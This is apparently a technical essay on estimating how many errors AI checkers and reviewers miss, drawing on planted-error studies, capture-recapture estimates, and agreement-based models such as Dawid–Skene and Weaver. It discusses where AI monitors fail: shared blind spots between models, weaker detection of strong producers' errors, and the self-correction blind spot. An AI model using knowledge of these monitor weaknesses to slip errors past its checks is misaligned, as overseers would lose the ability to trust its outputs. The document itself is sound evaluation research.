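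The checker then reads the altered and unaltered copies under the same settings. Several runs are worthwhile because a language model may find an error on one run and miss it on the next. Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker three times on each altered paper. Repeats reduce this noise, but three runs on 90 errors don't add any new errors to the sample.

A checker's measured catch rate can depend heavily on whether it must identify the planted error or only reject the claim. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) built ARATest, a program that checks whether a claim such as "method A beats method B on these datasets" agrees with the paper's own tables. They created 553 faults by altering table cells in two papers so that a true comparison became false. They gave the same evidence to ARATest and to two judges based on a language model, one of which could use a calculator. To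 get credit for a fault, a judge had to reject the claim and cite a comparison that the fault affected. By this standard, the judge without a calculator caught 342 faults, or 61.8%. In 127 of its 211 misses, it correctly rejected the claim but cited a different comparison. Counting those rejections would raise its catch rate to 85%.

The strict rule seems right for this experiment because 265 of the faults went into tables that already failed another part of the same claim. A judge could have rejected those claims without noticing the planted fault.

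If the checker makes the same report on the unaltered copy, the planted error didn't cause it, and the team can exclude it from scoring. Without the unaltered copy, true reports of other defects are hard to score. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models reviewing work with planted errors, counts such reports as false positives.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, made this comparison for a system that answers questions by writing SQL queries. The system scores each answer and then shows it, shows it with a warning or withholds it. They planted eight kinds of error in answers labelled right, with 60 examples of each. One kind used the wrong aggregate, such as an average in place of a sum. The system withheld 45 of those 60 altered answers, or 75%, but it had already withheld 23 of the 60 before the change.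 Of the other 37, it withheld 26 after the change, or 70%.

Subtracting 38% from 75% would give 37%, which understates detection because the 23 answers that the system had already withheld couldn't draw a new flag. The catch rate as defined earlier is still 75%, but a system that withheld 38% of answers at random would also "catch" 38% of planted errors. The 70% is therefore a better measure of whether the checks respond to the error. For a checker with a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, the 75% and 70% figures would be replaced by two nearly equal ones.

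### Catch rates on planted errors

The approach took its present form for language-model critics in 2024, with OpenAI's CriticGPT. CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, which is now outdated, but later studies use much the same design. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had caught it in code review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did.

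OpenAI also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. It didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder to find. A filter like this lowers the measured catch rate. Suppose a critic catches half of the candidate bugs 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. If contractors keep only the bugs it misses at least once in three tries, 27% of the easy bugs and 88% of the hard ones remain, and the critic's average catch rate on those is 59%.

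The AI Correctness Checker found an average of 60.0% of the 90 planted errors over the three runs. If the errors are independent, Wilson's formula gives an interval of about 50% to 70%. The catch rate was 66.7% for formulas, 61.9% for tables and figures, 55.9% for text and 53.8% for cross-references. The categories average only about 22 errors each, so a gap of 13 points could easily be due to chance, although Bianchi and colleagues call these differences substantial.

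ARATest, which applies fixed rules instead of a model's judgement, found all 553 faults in its experiment. The judge with a calculator found 319 (57.7%), fewer than the other judge, because it failed to complete 53 of its 504 checks. On the checks that both judges completed, it found slightly more faults. Neither ARATest nor the judges raised a false alarm on the 19 valid controls, but with so few controls, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%.

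ARATest's perfect score covers a narrow set of errors. Each planted error broke a comparison that ARATest already had instructions to check, and all 553 came from two papers. When He and colleagues tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 research projects, they obtained faithful, checkable versions of only 54, and ARATest reached a verdict on 40. The score also depends on how large the planted errors are relative to the differences ARATest ignores. In a test on 24 of the errors, it found all of them when it ignored differences of up to 0.005, but only six when it ignored differences of up to 0.02.

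Catch rates are much lower when the planted error affects a paper's argument. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The altered papers came from *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), which uses only errors that a reader can detect from the paper alone. ProReviewer, their own small model, trained to keep a log of evidence as it reads, mentioned the error in 27% of cases. The next-best system, which ran on a far larger model, mentioned it in 21%, and two other trained reviewers in 2% and 5%. ProReviewer's lead over the next-best system is about seven papers, so it could be partly luck. In some of its misses, ProReviewer recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review.

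Alharbi tested two open-weight models as reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. They found only 12.1% of the planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. Both models are older, so these rates probably don't apply to current systems. The rates also varied widely by type of error. With ordinary instructions and text-only manuscripts, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08, and 36% of the contradictory numbers. Qwen caught 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Pixtral-Large had also proposed the errors and judged whether each review found them, which makes the comparison between the two models less reliable. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed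 with 92.1%.

### Planted errors compared with the producer's own

Venkat and Anjali could compare the two directly because GPT-5.1, the model answering the questions, also got 410 of 1,515 questions wrong on its own. The scoring system withheld only 43.7% of those wrong answers.

By contrast, the system withheld every planted error of the four kinds that it detects with fixed rules, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist. For the four kinds that depend on a language-model judge, it withheld 70% to 90%:

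| Error | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: time window shifted by a year | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| Planted: wrong aggregate | 75.0% | 38.3% |
| Planted: sort order or comparison reversed | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Planted: part of the answer left out | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1's own errors | 43.7% | 35.7% |

For the planted errors, the last column covers the same 60 answers before the change. For GPT-5.1's own errors, it covers all the answers labelled right.

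The gap is larger after allowing for the right answers that the system withholds. A natural error has no unaltered copy to compare it with, so nobody can directly count the flags it causes. But if wrong answers draw unrelated flags as often as right ones do, the system catches (c − f) / (1 − f) of the errors that don't draw unrelated flags. This formula gives 55% to 83% for the four planted kinds, below the direct counts of 70% to 91%. For GPT-5.1's own errors, it gives 12%.

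The results on planted errors made the system look much more useful than it was. The catch rate averaged 77.5% across the four judge-based kinds of planted error. At that rate, 11.5% of the answers that users see would be wrong. The actual share was 24.5%, only slightly better than the 27% without any checking.

Bad labels could explain some of this, since a language model decided which answers were wrong. A later version of the labeller changed 114 labels from wrong to right. If those 114 answers were right and the system withheld them at the usual rate for right answers, it would have withheld about 47% of the answers still labelled wrong, so mislabelling explains little of the gap. On Spider, a second set of questions, the system used the same score and withheld 54.8% of wrong answers and 49.0% of right ones.

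There are several likely reasons why the planted errors were easier.

Planted errors tend to be local, because researchers want each error to have a clear location so that they can score the checker. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), for example, planted exactly one error in each chain of reasoning, and for one benchmark it used only the two formats that allowed a clean edit. Real errors can be spread over many parts of an answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that CriticGPT was tested only on errors that a reviewer could point to in one place.

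Planted errors also tend to contradict something nearby, because the rest of the output still fits the correct version. For example, a changed number in an abstract conflicts with the table it came from. By contrast, a producer that makes a mistake early on usually builds the rest of its answer around it, so there is no conflict to notice. Venkat and Anjali removed some of these contradictions by running each altered query and having the model rewrite its answer to fit the result. But a query that sorts in the wrong direction still conflicts with the question.

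They give an illustrative case with no such conflict. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the rows that name the state in the location column and answers 2. The true answer is 213, but the count misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The column exists and the query counts the matching rows correctly, so a checker would have to know the database's history to catch the error.

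The choice of error types also affects the measured catch rate. Venkat and Anjali took their eight kinds from the list of failures that the score was designed to catch. This is a sensible way to test whether each check works, but it makes a high catch rate more likely. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model caught 31% of planted omissions when asked in general terms to find flaws in chains of reasoning, and 79% when its prompt was based on a list of error types, with a 20% false-alarm rate in both cases. A team that plants the same kinds of error that its checker's instructions describe will probably get a figure closer to 79%.

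Another reason is that planted errors go into outputs that the producer got right, which probably come from easier tasks on average. Natural errors are concentrated in tasks that are hard for the producer, and those tasks may also be hard for a checker built on a similar model. None of these studies separates the effects of the causes, so it's unclear which matters most.

Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. OpenAI tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that the inserted ones were harder for people to find and more severe on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's own bugs were easy in general, because the natural set contained only bugs that a human rater had already caught, and contractors had made the inserted ones hard on purpose. A collection of known natural errors can be biased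 towards easy cases in the same way as a list of user complaints.

### Narrowing the gap

The easiest improvement is to match the natural mix of errors. If a labelled sample shows that a share w₁ of the producer's errors are of the first kind, w₂ of the second and so on, and the checker catches c₁, c₂ and so on of the planted errors of each kind, the reweighted catch rate is

c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

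The weights can change the catch rate a lot. With Alharbi's figures for Pixtral-Large, an equal mix of invalid statistical claims and contradictory numbers gives about 52%, while an equal mix of contradictory numbers and reversed trends gives 18%.

Reweighting helps only if the planted kinds of error cover the natural ones and are about as hard to find. In the text-to-SQL study, the system withheld between 70% and 100% of the errors of each planted kind, so no weighted average of those rates could be as low as the 43.7% it withheld of GPT-5.1's own errors. Those errors must have included kinds that weren't planted, or harder examples of the kinds that were.

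Planted errors match real ones better when the producer generates them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* suggests training models to insert the kind of subtle errors that models naturally make. It may be simpler to run the producer on tasks that have tests or known answers and keep its wrong attempts. These contain real errors, along with the later mistakes that follow from them, and the tests or known answers identify them without anyone reading thousands of outputs. However, tasks with known answers may be easier to check than the producer's everyday work. Real errors are also available for research papers. Some earlier studies cited by *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* used retracted papers whose authors had reported the errors.

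Training experiments also suggest that it matters whose errors a team uses. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to recognise and correct planted errors in simple tasks such as multiplication. Two of the models did more than 40 percentage points worse on errors a model had made naturally than on planted ones. These experiments were about training models to correct errors, so they don't give a catch rate for any checker, but they are evidence against treating planted errors as interchangeable with real ones.

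Even with a good match, a team should report the catch rates on planted and natural errors separately. The checker that does better on planted errors may not do better on natural ones. For example, CriticGPT without its extra search step missed inserted bugs much less often than ChatGPT did, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. OpenAI attributes this partly to CriticGPT making fewer and more careful claims, and partly to its having less training compute. The two tests used different measures, so they don't show a clean reversal, but they do make it doubtful that a team can rank checkers on planted errors alone.

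Planted errors are still useful for failures that are too rare to sample. Venkat and Anjali's system checks for codes, such as −1, that mark missing values and shouldn't be treated as real numbers. The benchmark contained few of these codes, so planting was the only way to test the check. Planted errors also help find weaknesses. A reviewer that misses every reversed trend when it has been given the contradicting table is unlikely to catch subtler errors.

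A small sample of natural errors usually gives a better estimate of the residual error rate than a large set of planted ones. Suppose a team's checker catches 400 of 500 planted errors (80%) but only 20 of 50 natural errors found by random labelling (40%). The 95% confidence interval for the natural catch rate is wide, about 28% to 54%, but it excludes 80%, so the team should use 40% when it calculates how many errors get through.

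## Estimating missed errors from the overlap between checkers

Finding even 50 of the producer's natural errors by labelling a random sample takes a lot of work when errors are rare. A second checker can find them with less effort, and the team can then count how many of them the first checker also found.

Ecologists have long estimated the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching some more. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake. Software engineers use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many bugs an inspection has missed.

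Suppose an AI producer's work contains N errors. Checker A catches a share c₁ of them and checker B a share c₂, so A finds a = c₁N errors and B finds b = c₂N. If B is as likely to find an error that A caught as one that A missed, the number they both find is m = c₁c₂N. Multiplying a by b and dividing by m leaves N, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = ab / m, and c₁ = m / b.

If checker A finds 40 real errors, checker B finds 30, and both find 20 of the same ones, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. A caught 20 of B's 30 errors, so its estimated catch rate is 0.67.

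| | B found | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A missed | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

It is easy to divide the overlap by the wrong count. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, a blog post that derives the same formula, gives an example where internal engineers find 40 bugs, outside researchers find 20, and 4 are common to both. The outsiders found 4 of the engineers' 40 bugs, or 10%, so the formula gives 20 / 0.10 = 200 bugs in total. The post instead divides 4 by the outsiders' own 20 finds, which gives 20% and a total of 100.

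The estimate is also imprecise when the counts are small. A's catch rate of 0.67 is based on 30 errors, and its 95% Wilson interval is 0.49 to 0.81. If the two checkers have no errors in common, the overlap formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Software teams have mainly used the method to decide when to stop inspecting. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a document probably still has many undiscovered defects if most of the known ones were each found by only one inspector, and few if several inspectors found the same ones. The paper says a suitable estimate requires at least four inspectors.

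### Confirming, matching and independence

Someone has to confirm that every finding is real. If A also reports 20 false errors that B doesn't, the estimated total rises from 60 to 90 and B's estimated catch rate falls from 50% to 33%. False errors that both checkers report raise both estimated catch rates. Ten of those alone would put A's rate at 30 out of 40, or 75%.

The team also has to recognise when two findings describe the same error. If it misses 5 of the 20 matches, the estimated total rises to 80 and A's rate falls to 50%. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *PROBE*, where they asked coding agents to find bugs in old snapshots of 20 software repositories and compared the reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. A filter kept pairs of reports with similar wording, code or location, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether fixing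 the cause of either bug would also fix the other. In a test against expert labels, 98.8% of its matches were right and it found 97.6% of the true matches.

Independence is much harder to secure. Hiding the checkers' reports from each other is necessary but not enough, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each checker has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each checker finds 50 errors, and both find 34 of the same ones. The estimated catch rate is 34 out of 50, or 68%, when the true rate is 50%.

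With more checkers, a team can allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the models used in software engineering into four types, by whether bugs differ in how easy they are to find and whether inspectors differ in skill. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate allows only for differences in skill. Two of the three estimators that the paper lists as the most studied and effective allow for differences between bugs.

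### Errors that both checkers miss

None of these models can count errors that no checker can find. Suppose that, besides the 60 errors in the first example, there are 40 that neither A nor B can detect. The true total is then 100, and A's catch rate is 0.40. But A still finds 40 errors and B still finds 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate of A's catch rate remains 0.67. Shared blind spots make the estimated catch rate too high, and this bias can't be detected from the counts.

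Paina and colleagues' results suggest how large the bias can be. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on the same repositories, and on average 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another run. Anyone who treated two runs as independent checkers would conclude that each finds 57% of the bugs. Yet a run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Those aren't a random sample of all bugs, so the overall catch rate may differ from 7.6%, but 57% is clearly too high. A run reports about 2,800 bugs, so a 57% catch rate would imply about 4,900 in total, but the ten runs together reported about 7,500 different ones (some of them false).

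Different models tend to find the same bugs, though less so than runs of a single model. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a maintainers' bug that all nine Luna runs found, but a 5% chance of finding one that no Luna run found. If the models found bugs independently, the two figures would be about the same.

The maintainers' fixes could reveal this because people find bugs in other ways, such as looking at what the software displays. A team can also use a human tester as a third checker. Suppose the tester finds 20 of the 100 errors, and is no more likely to find the ones that A and B can detect. On average, A will have caught 8 of those 20. This gives A an estimated catch rate of 40%, with an interval of 22% to 61%, so the 67% estimated from its overlap with B would look doubtful.

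Another AI model may share too many of the first one's errors to serve as the second checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer, which suggests mixing developers. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared 32 language models with human labels on three datasets, and all 32 disagreed with the humans on 38, 8 and 4 items. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item per dataset. Some of those items may be hard, or the human labels may be wrong, but adding another model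 probably wouldn't settle which.

People seem to find things that models miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which papers to include in a literature review. Seven of the 316 eligible papers appeared in only one set, always a human one. The study couldn't count eligible papers that all of its original screening workflows missed, because nobody checked those papers for eligibility.

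People can label a random sample of the outputs that both checkers passed. This directly estimates how many errors both missed, without a third checker that searches everything, but it requires the number of labels described earlier.

Planting errors is an easier way to measure how often checkers miss the same ones. If A and B each miss 30% of the planted errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 9%. A much higher figure suggests a shared blind spot. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used planted defects to test models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, because Claude had both written and audited the original system. The three models missed different defects, and together they found them all. This is mildly reassuring, but every model may still miss the errors that the producer itself makes.

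### Code review by several model families

Low overlap between AI reviewers can be mistaken for evidence that a panel of them catches nearly everything. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026), a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analysed two months of reviews at one software team. Two to four models independently reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, and a person then decided which findings were real. The analysis covers 154 confirmed issues and eight model versions from five providers.

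Seven of the eight versions found between 47% and 64% of the confirmed issues in the work they reviewed, and Gemini 3.1 found 15%. GPT-5.5, which had the largest sample, found 59.5% of 111 issues. The intervals for the seven better versions all overlap and no artifact went to all eight, so these results aren't enough to rank them. A Claude model also helped draft the list of confirmed issues, and Claude models were among the reviewers.

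Of the 154 issues, 87 were found by only one model. Stone measures the overlap between two models as the number of issues both found divided by the number either found. The median for pairs from different families was about 0.37, which Stone interprets as a sign that providers have different blind spots. But two independent checkers that each catch half of all errors would have an overlap of 0.33, since both would find 25% of the errors and at least one would find 75%. So 0.37 isn't unusually low, and we can't tell from it whether the models also share blind spots.

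The denominator of the recall figures consists almost entirely of issues that some model found, so Stone treats the figures as upper limits and says they are no evidence that the panel is complete. The overlap between two models gives a rough idea of how much the figures overstate recall. On the work they both reviewed, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 34 distinct issues. Both models found 10 of these, which makes 44 finds in total. If each model made about half of the finds, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 48 issues, and each model caught about 45% of them, compared with their reported recalls of 58% and 61%. Even 45% is too high if the two models tend to miss the same issues, and the team did find severe defects at later stages that several rounds of multi-model review had missed.

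The same denominator affects the study's case for adding a second provider. Average coverage rises from 33.6% of the 154 issues with one provider to 57.1% with two and 100% with five, though the 100% is true by construction. The 33.6% is lower than a catch rate would be, because its denominator includes issues in work that a provider never reviewed. For example, Kimi K2.6 found 47 of the 100 issues it had a chance to find, but the coverage figures use 47 of 154. A second provider probably helps, but some of the apparent gain comes from it reviewing work that the first didn't.

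### When nobody recorded the overlap

Some checkers report how many errors a document contains but not where they are, so one checker's findings can't be matched to another's. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the counts from two inspectors, A and B, can still be enough to estimate each inspector's catch rate. If both inspectors are finding real defects, their counts will tend to be high for the same items. Under their model, the covariance of the two counts equals the average number of defects per item that both inspectors find. Dividing this covariance by B's average count gives A's catch rate.

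If A finds 4 errors per document on average, B finds 3 and the covariance is 2, then A's catch rate is 2/3, B's is 1/2 and the average document contains 6 errors. These are the same rates as in the first example, but estimating them from the covariance takes far more data than estimating them from matched findings. With 100 documents, the standard error of A's rate is about 0.14 by Gadrich and Katriel's formula, but it would be about 0.03 with matched findings from the same documents.

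Their model also requires the number of defects per item to follow a Poisson distribution with the same mean for every item. AI-written documents are unlikely to satisfy this, since long or difficult ones contain more errors. If half the documents average 3 errors and half average 9, the covariance is two and a half times what it would be if they all averaged 6, and A's estimated catch rate becomes an impossible 167%. The method is better suited to items of similar length and difficulty.

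### Inferring catch rates from agreement

Many checkers only pass or flag each output, but a team can still estimate their catch rates from how often they agree. The standard approach is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it as estimating how common each true label is and how often each checker confuses one label with another. The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an output is right or wrong, one checker's verdict gives no further information about another's.

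*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI checkers in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B produces 100 answers to each question, and 33 smaller or similar-sized models score them. Weaver converts each score into a pass or a flag, drops checkers whose pass rates look implausible for the difficulty of the questions, and estimates the error rates of the rest.

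Let p be the share of answers that are right. A checker passes a right answer with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − c. If two checkers are conditionally independent, the share of answers that both pass is

p(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) + (1 − p)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂).

Weaver measures this share for every pair of checkers, along with each checker's pass rate, p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c). It then searches for the values of c and f that fit these numbers best. Two checkers give three equations for four unknown rates, so the method needs at least three checkers.

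With three checkers, the equations have a simple solution. The covariance between two checkers' passes is p(1 − p)J₁J₂, where J is Youden's c − f. If C₁₂, C₁₃ and C₂₃ are the three covariances, then

J₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / [C₂₃ p(1 − p)],

taking the positive root on the assumption that the checkers are better than chance. A checker that flags a share r of all answers has a catch rate of r + pJ.

The covariances don't determine p, so Weaver estimates it from a labelled set of about 1% of the data, sometimes only 5 to 10 questions. It also uses these labels to choose the cut-off between a pass and a flag. There are too few labels to learn good weights for 33 checkers directly. Weights learned that way gave accuracy 20.1% lower on average than weights learned from all the labels.

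A mistake in p can still change the estimates a lot. In the invented example below, 80% of answers are right and each checker flags 20% of them. The third column shows the estimates the team would get if it believed 90% were right. In the last column, p is correct, but B misses every error that A misses.

| Checker | True catch rate | Estimate with p too high | Estimate with A and B's shared misses |
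|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 92% | 84% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| C | 52% | 68% | 44% |

The shared misses make A and B agree more often, which the model treats as evidence that both are accurate. It also underestimates the accuracy of C, the only checker that doesn't share those misses. A system that weights checkers by these estimates would then give the least weight to the checker most likely to catch what the others miss.

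Weaver chooses answers well, picking a correct one 87.7% of the time on average across four benchmarks. Choosing the most common answer was right 72.2% of the time, and a perfect checker would have reached 91.9%. This is only weak evidence that Weaver's estimated catch rates are accurate, because weights can be good enough for choosing between answers even if the catch rates behind them are fairly inaccurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that each added checker helps less, because the checkers have correlated biases on hard examples.

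With more labels, a team can test conditional independence directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures each judge's error rates separately for easy, medium and hard items, then calculates how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges were independent within each group. If the actual majority vote is less accurate, the judges share errors that this grouping by difficulty doesn't explain.

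*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that correctness is the only shared influence on judges' scores. Its model includes others, such as a preference for long answers, and reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores. The shared influence that represents quality must still be identified. For continuous scores, the method picks the strongest one by default, which would be wrong if the strongest were a bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples where that is a concern.

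## What raises and lowers the catch rate

A catch rate measured on one producer's errors can be badly wrong for another's. On mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B catches 68% of the wrong answers given by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but only 17% of those given by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A checker's catch rate also depends on the task, what the checker can look up, how readily it flags answers, and what the surrounding system does with its verdict.

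### Stronger producers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models check answers from all 15, using about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They calculated catch rates only on problems that every producer had got wrong at least once, so the strong producers' errors didn't simply come from harder problems. For nearly every checker, the catch rate fell as the producer got stronger. The false-alarm rate fell too, but only slightly.

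They think this is because weak models make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, which leaves little for a checker to notice. When they had another model label the solutions, it found fewer obvious errors in those from stronger producers. The similarity between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 may also explain some of the fall from 68% to 17%, but checkers from other model families show the same pattern.

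A drop in the catch rate can undo much of the benefit a team expects from a better producer. Suppose a producer gets 20% of its outputs wrong, and the checker has a catch rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The residual error rate is 7.7%. The team then switches to a producer that gets only 5% wrong. If the catch rate stayed at 68%, the residual error rate would fall to 1.7%. If the catch rate dropped to 17%, the residual error rate would be 4.4%, barely better than the producer's 5% without a check.

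The same effect makes weak producers look better after checking. On 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Models that check their own work

Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Checking across families gave the largest gains, and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

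Some of the gap between self-checking and cross-family checking may come from differences in the producers' strength rather than favouritism towards familiar reasoning. A strong model that checks its own answers is checking a strong producer. For cross-family checks, Lu and colleagues average over all the other families' models, many of which are weaker, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that weaker models' errors are easier to catch.

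Lu and colleagues also measured similarity more directly, by converting 12 models' solutions into vectors and comparing each pair of models. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from producers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. Producer strength could still explain part of this, since two strong models may write similar solutions simply because both solve problems well.

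Self-checking may also give poor results because some models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error that remains in a Qwen3 answer has therefore usually survived one check by the same model. Lu and colleagues' hypothesis that a second check would catch few of these errors seems reasonable.

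It can also matter whether an error appears in the model's own reply or in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error in both places and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative shortfall:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. This figure measures how much less often models correct errors in their own replies than errors in a user's message, not the share of their own errors they leave uncorrected. For example, on 448 faulty solutions written by language models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 48.9% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 49.1% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot is only 0.5%, although it left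 more than half of the errors uncorrected in both cases.

The blind spot also explains few of the errors that models make naturally and leave uncorrected. When Tsui presented such errors as coming from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

A checker that reads the output in a new conversation already sees it as someone else's text, so the blind spot is mainly a problem for systems that ask a model to continue its own reply and fix it. Even there, it may be avoidable. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Adding "Wait" raised the share of inserted errors that Qwen3-32B corrected in its non-thinking mode from 4.5% to 79.3%. Every answer in these tests was wrong to begin with, so the tests can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

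### When a second model helps

If a model is weak at checking its own work, another model can check it instead. *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested this on 30 pieces of work in Korean: code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 and then planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed the work in fresh sessions, with or without the original request.

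| Reviewer | Planted errors found, work only | Planted errors found, work and request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-5.4 found the most errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found fewer than Claude did in its own work, so using a different developer's model doesn't help if that model is a weaker reviewer. The study tested for significance using F1, a score that combines recall with precision, and no other developer's model differed significantly from Claude.

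Combining reviews gave the clearest benefit. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 95% interval for the difference is 6.7 to 22 percentage points. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work where all the reviews succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, and only a little from using two different models.

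Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their catches had been independent, together they would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%.

All of these percentages are rough. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and it could count a comment on the right line as a catch even if the comment described a different problem. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage because 20 of its 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Claude found 56 errors in that run, which the headline comparison uses, but 37 and 29 in the next two.

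The study recommends using the same model to review code and a different one to review documents. For documents, all six arrangements with another developer's model had a higher F1 than any of the four with Claude. For code, Claude had the highest F1 because it raised fewer false alarms. However, GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%), so these results give no reason to prefer Claude for code if a team cares mainly about missed errors.

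### Stronger checkers and different tasks

Using a larger model as the checker lowers the false-alarm rate more reliably than it raises the catch rate. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, larger models consistently rejected fewer right answers, but they often accepted more wrong ones, especially from models in their own family.

Zhou and colleagues found that the value of a stronger checker depends on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy (the average of c and 1 − f) rose steadily with the checker's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%. When the producer was strong, GPT-4o did little better as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. These models are old, so the exact levels probably don't apply to current checkers.

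The share of wrong answers that checkers caught showed no consistent trend as problems got harder, but checkers rejected more right answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to checkers often solving the problem themselves and rejecting answers that differ from their own solutions, which are more likely to be wrong on hard problems. They found a mistake of this kind in 39.1% of the cases where a checker rejected a right answer to a hard problem.

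The kind of task seems to matter more. A completed Sudoku takes much less work to check than to solve, because the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box follows the rules. Checking the answer to a factual question usually requires knowing the fact. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions about science and general knowledge. Gains were also smaller on matrix multiplication, perhaps because the checker has to repeat much of the calculation.

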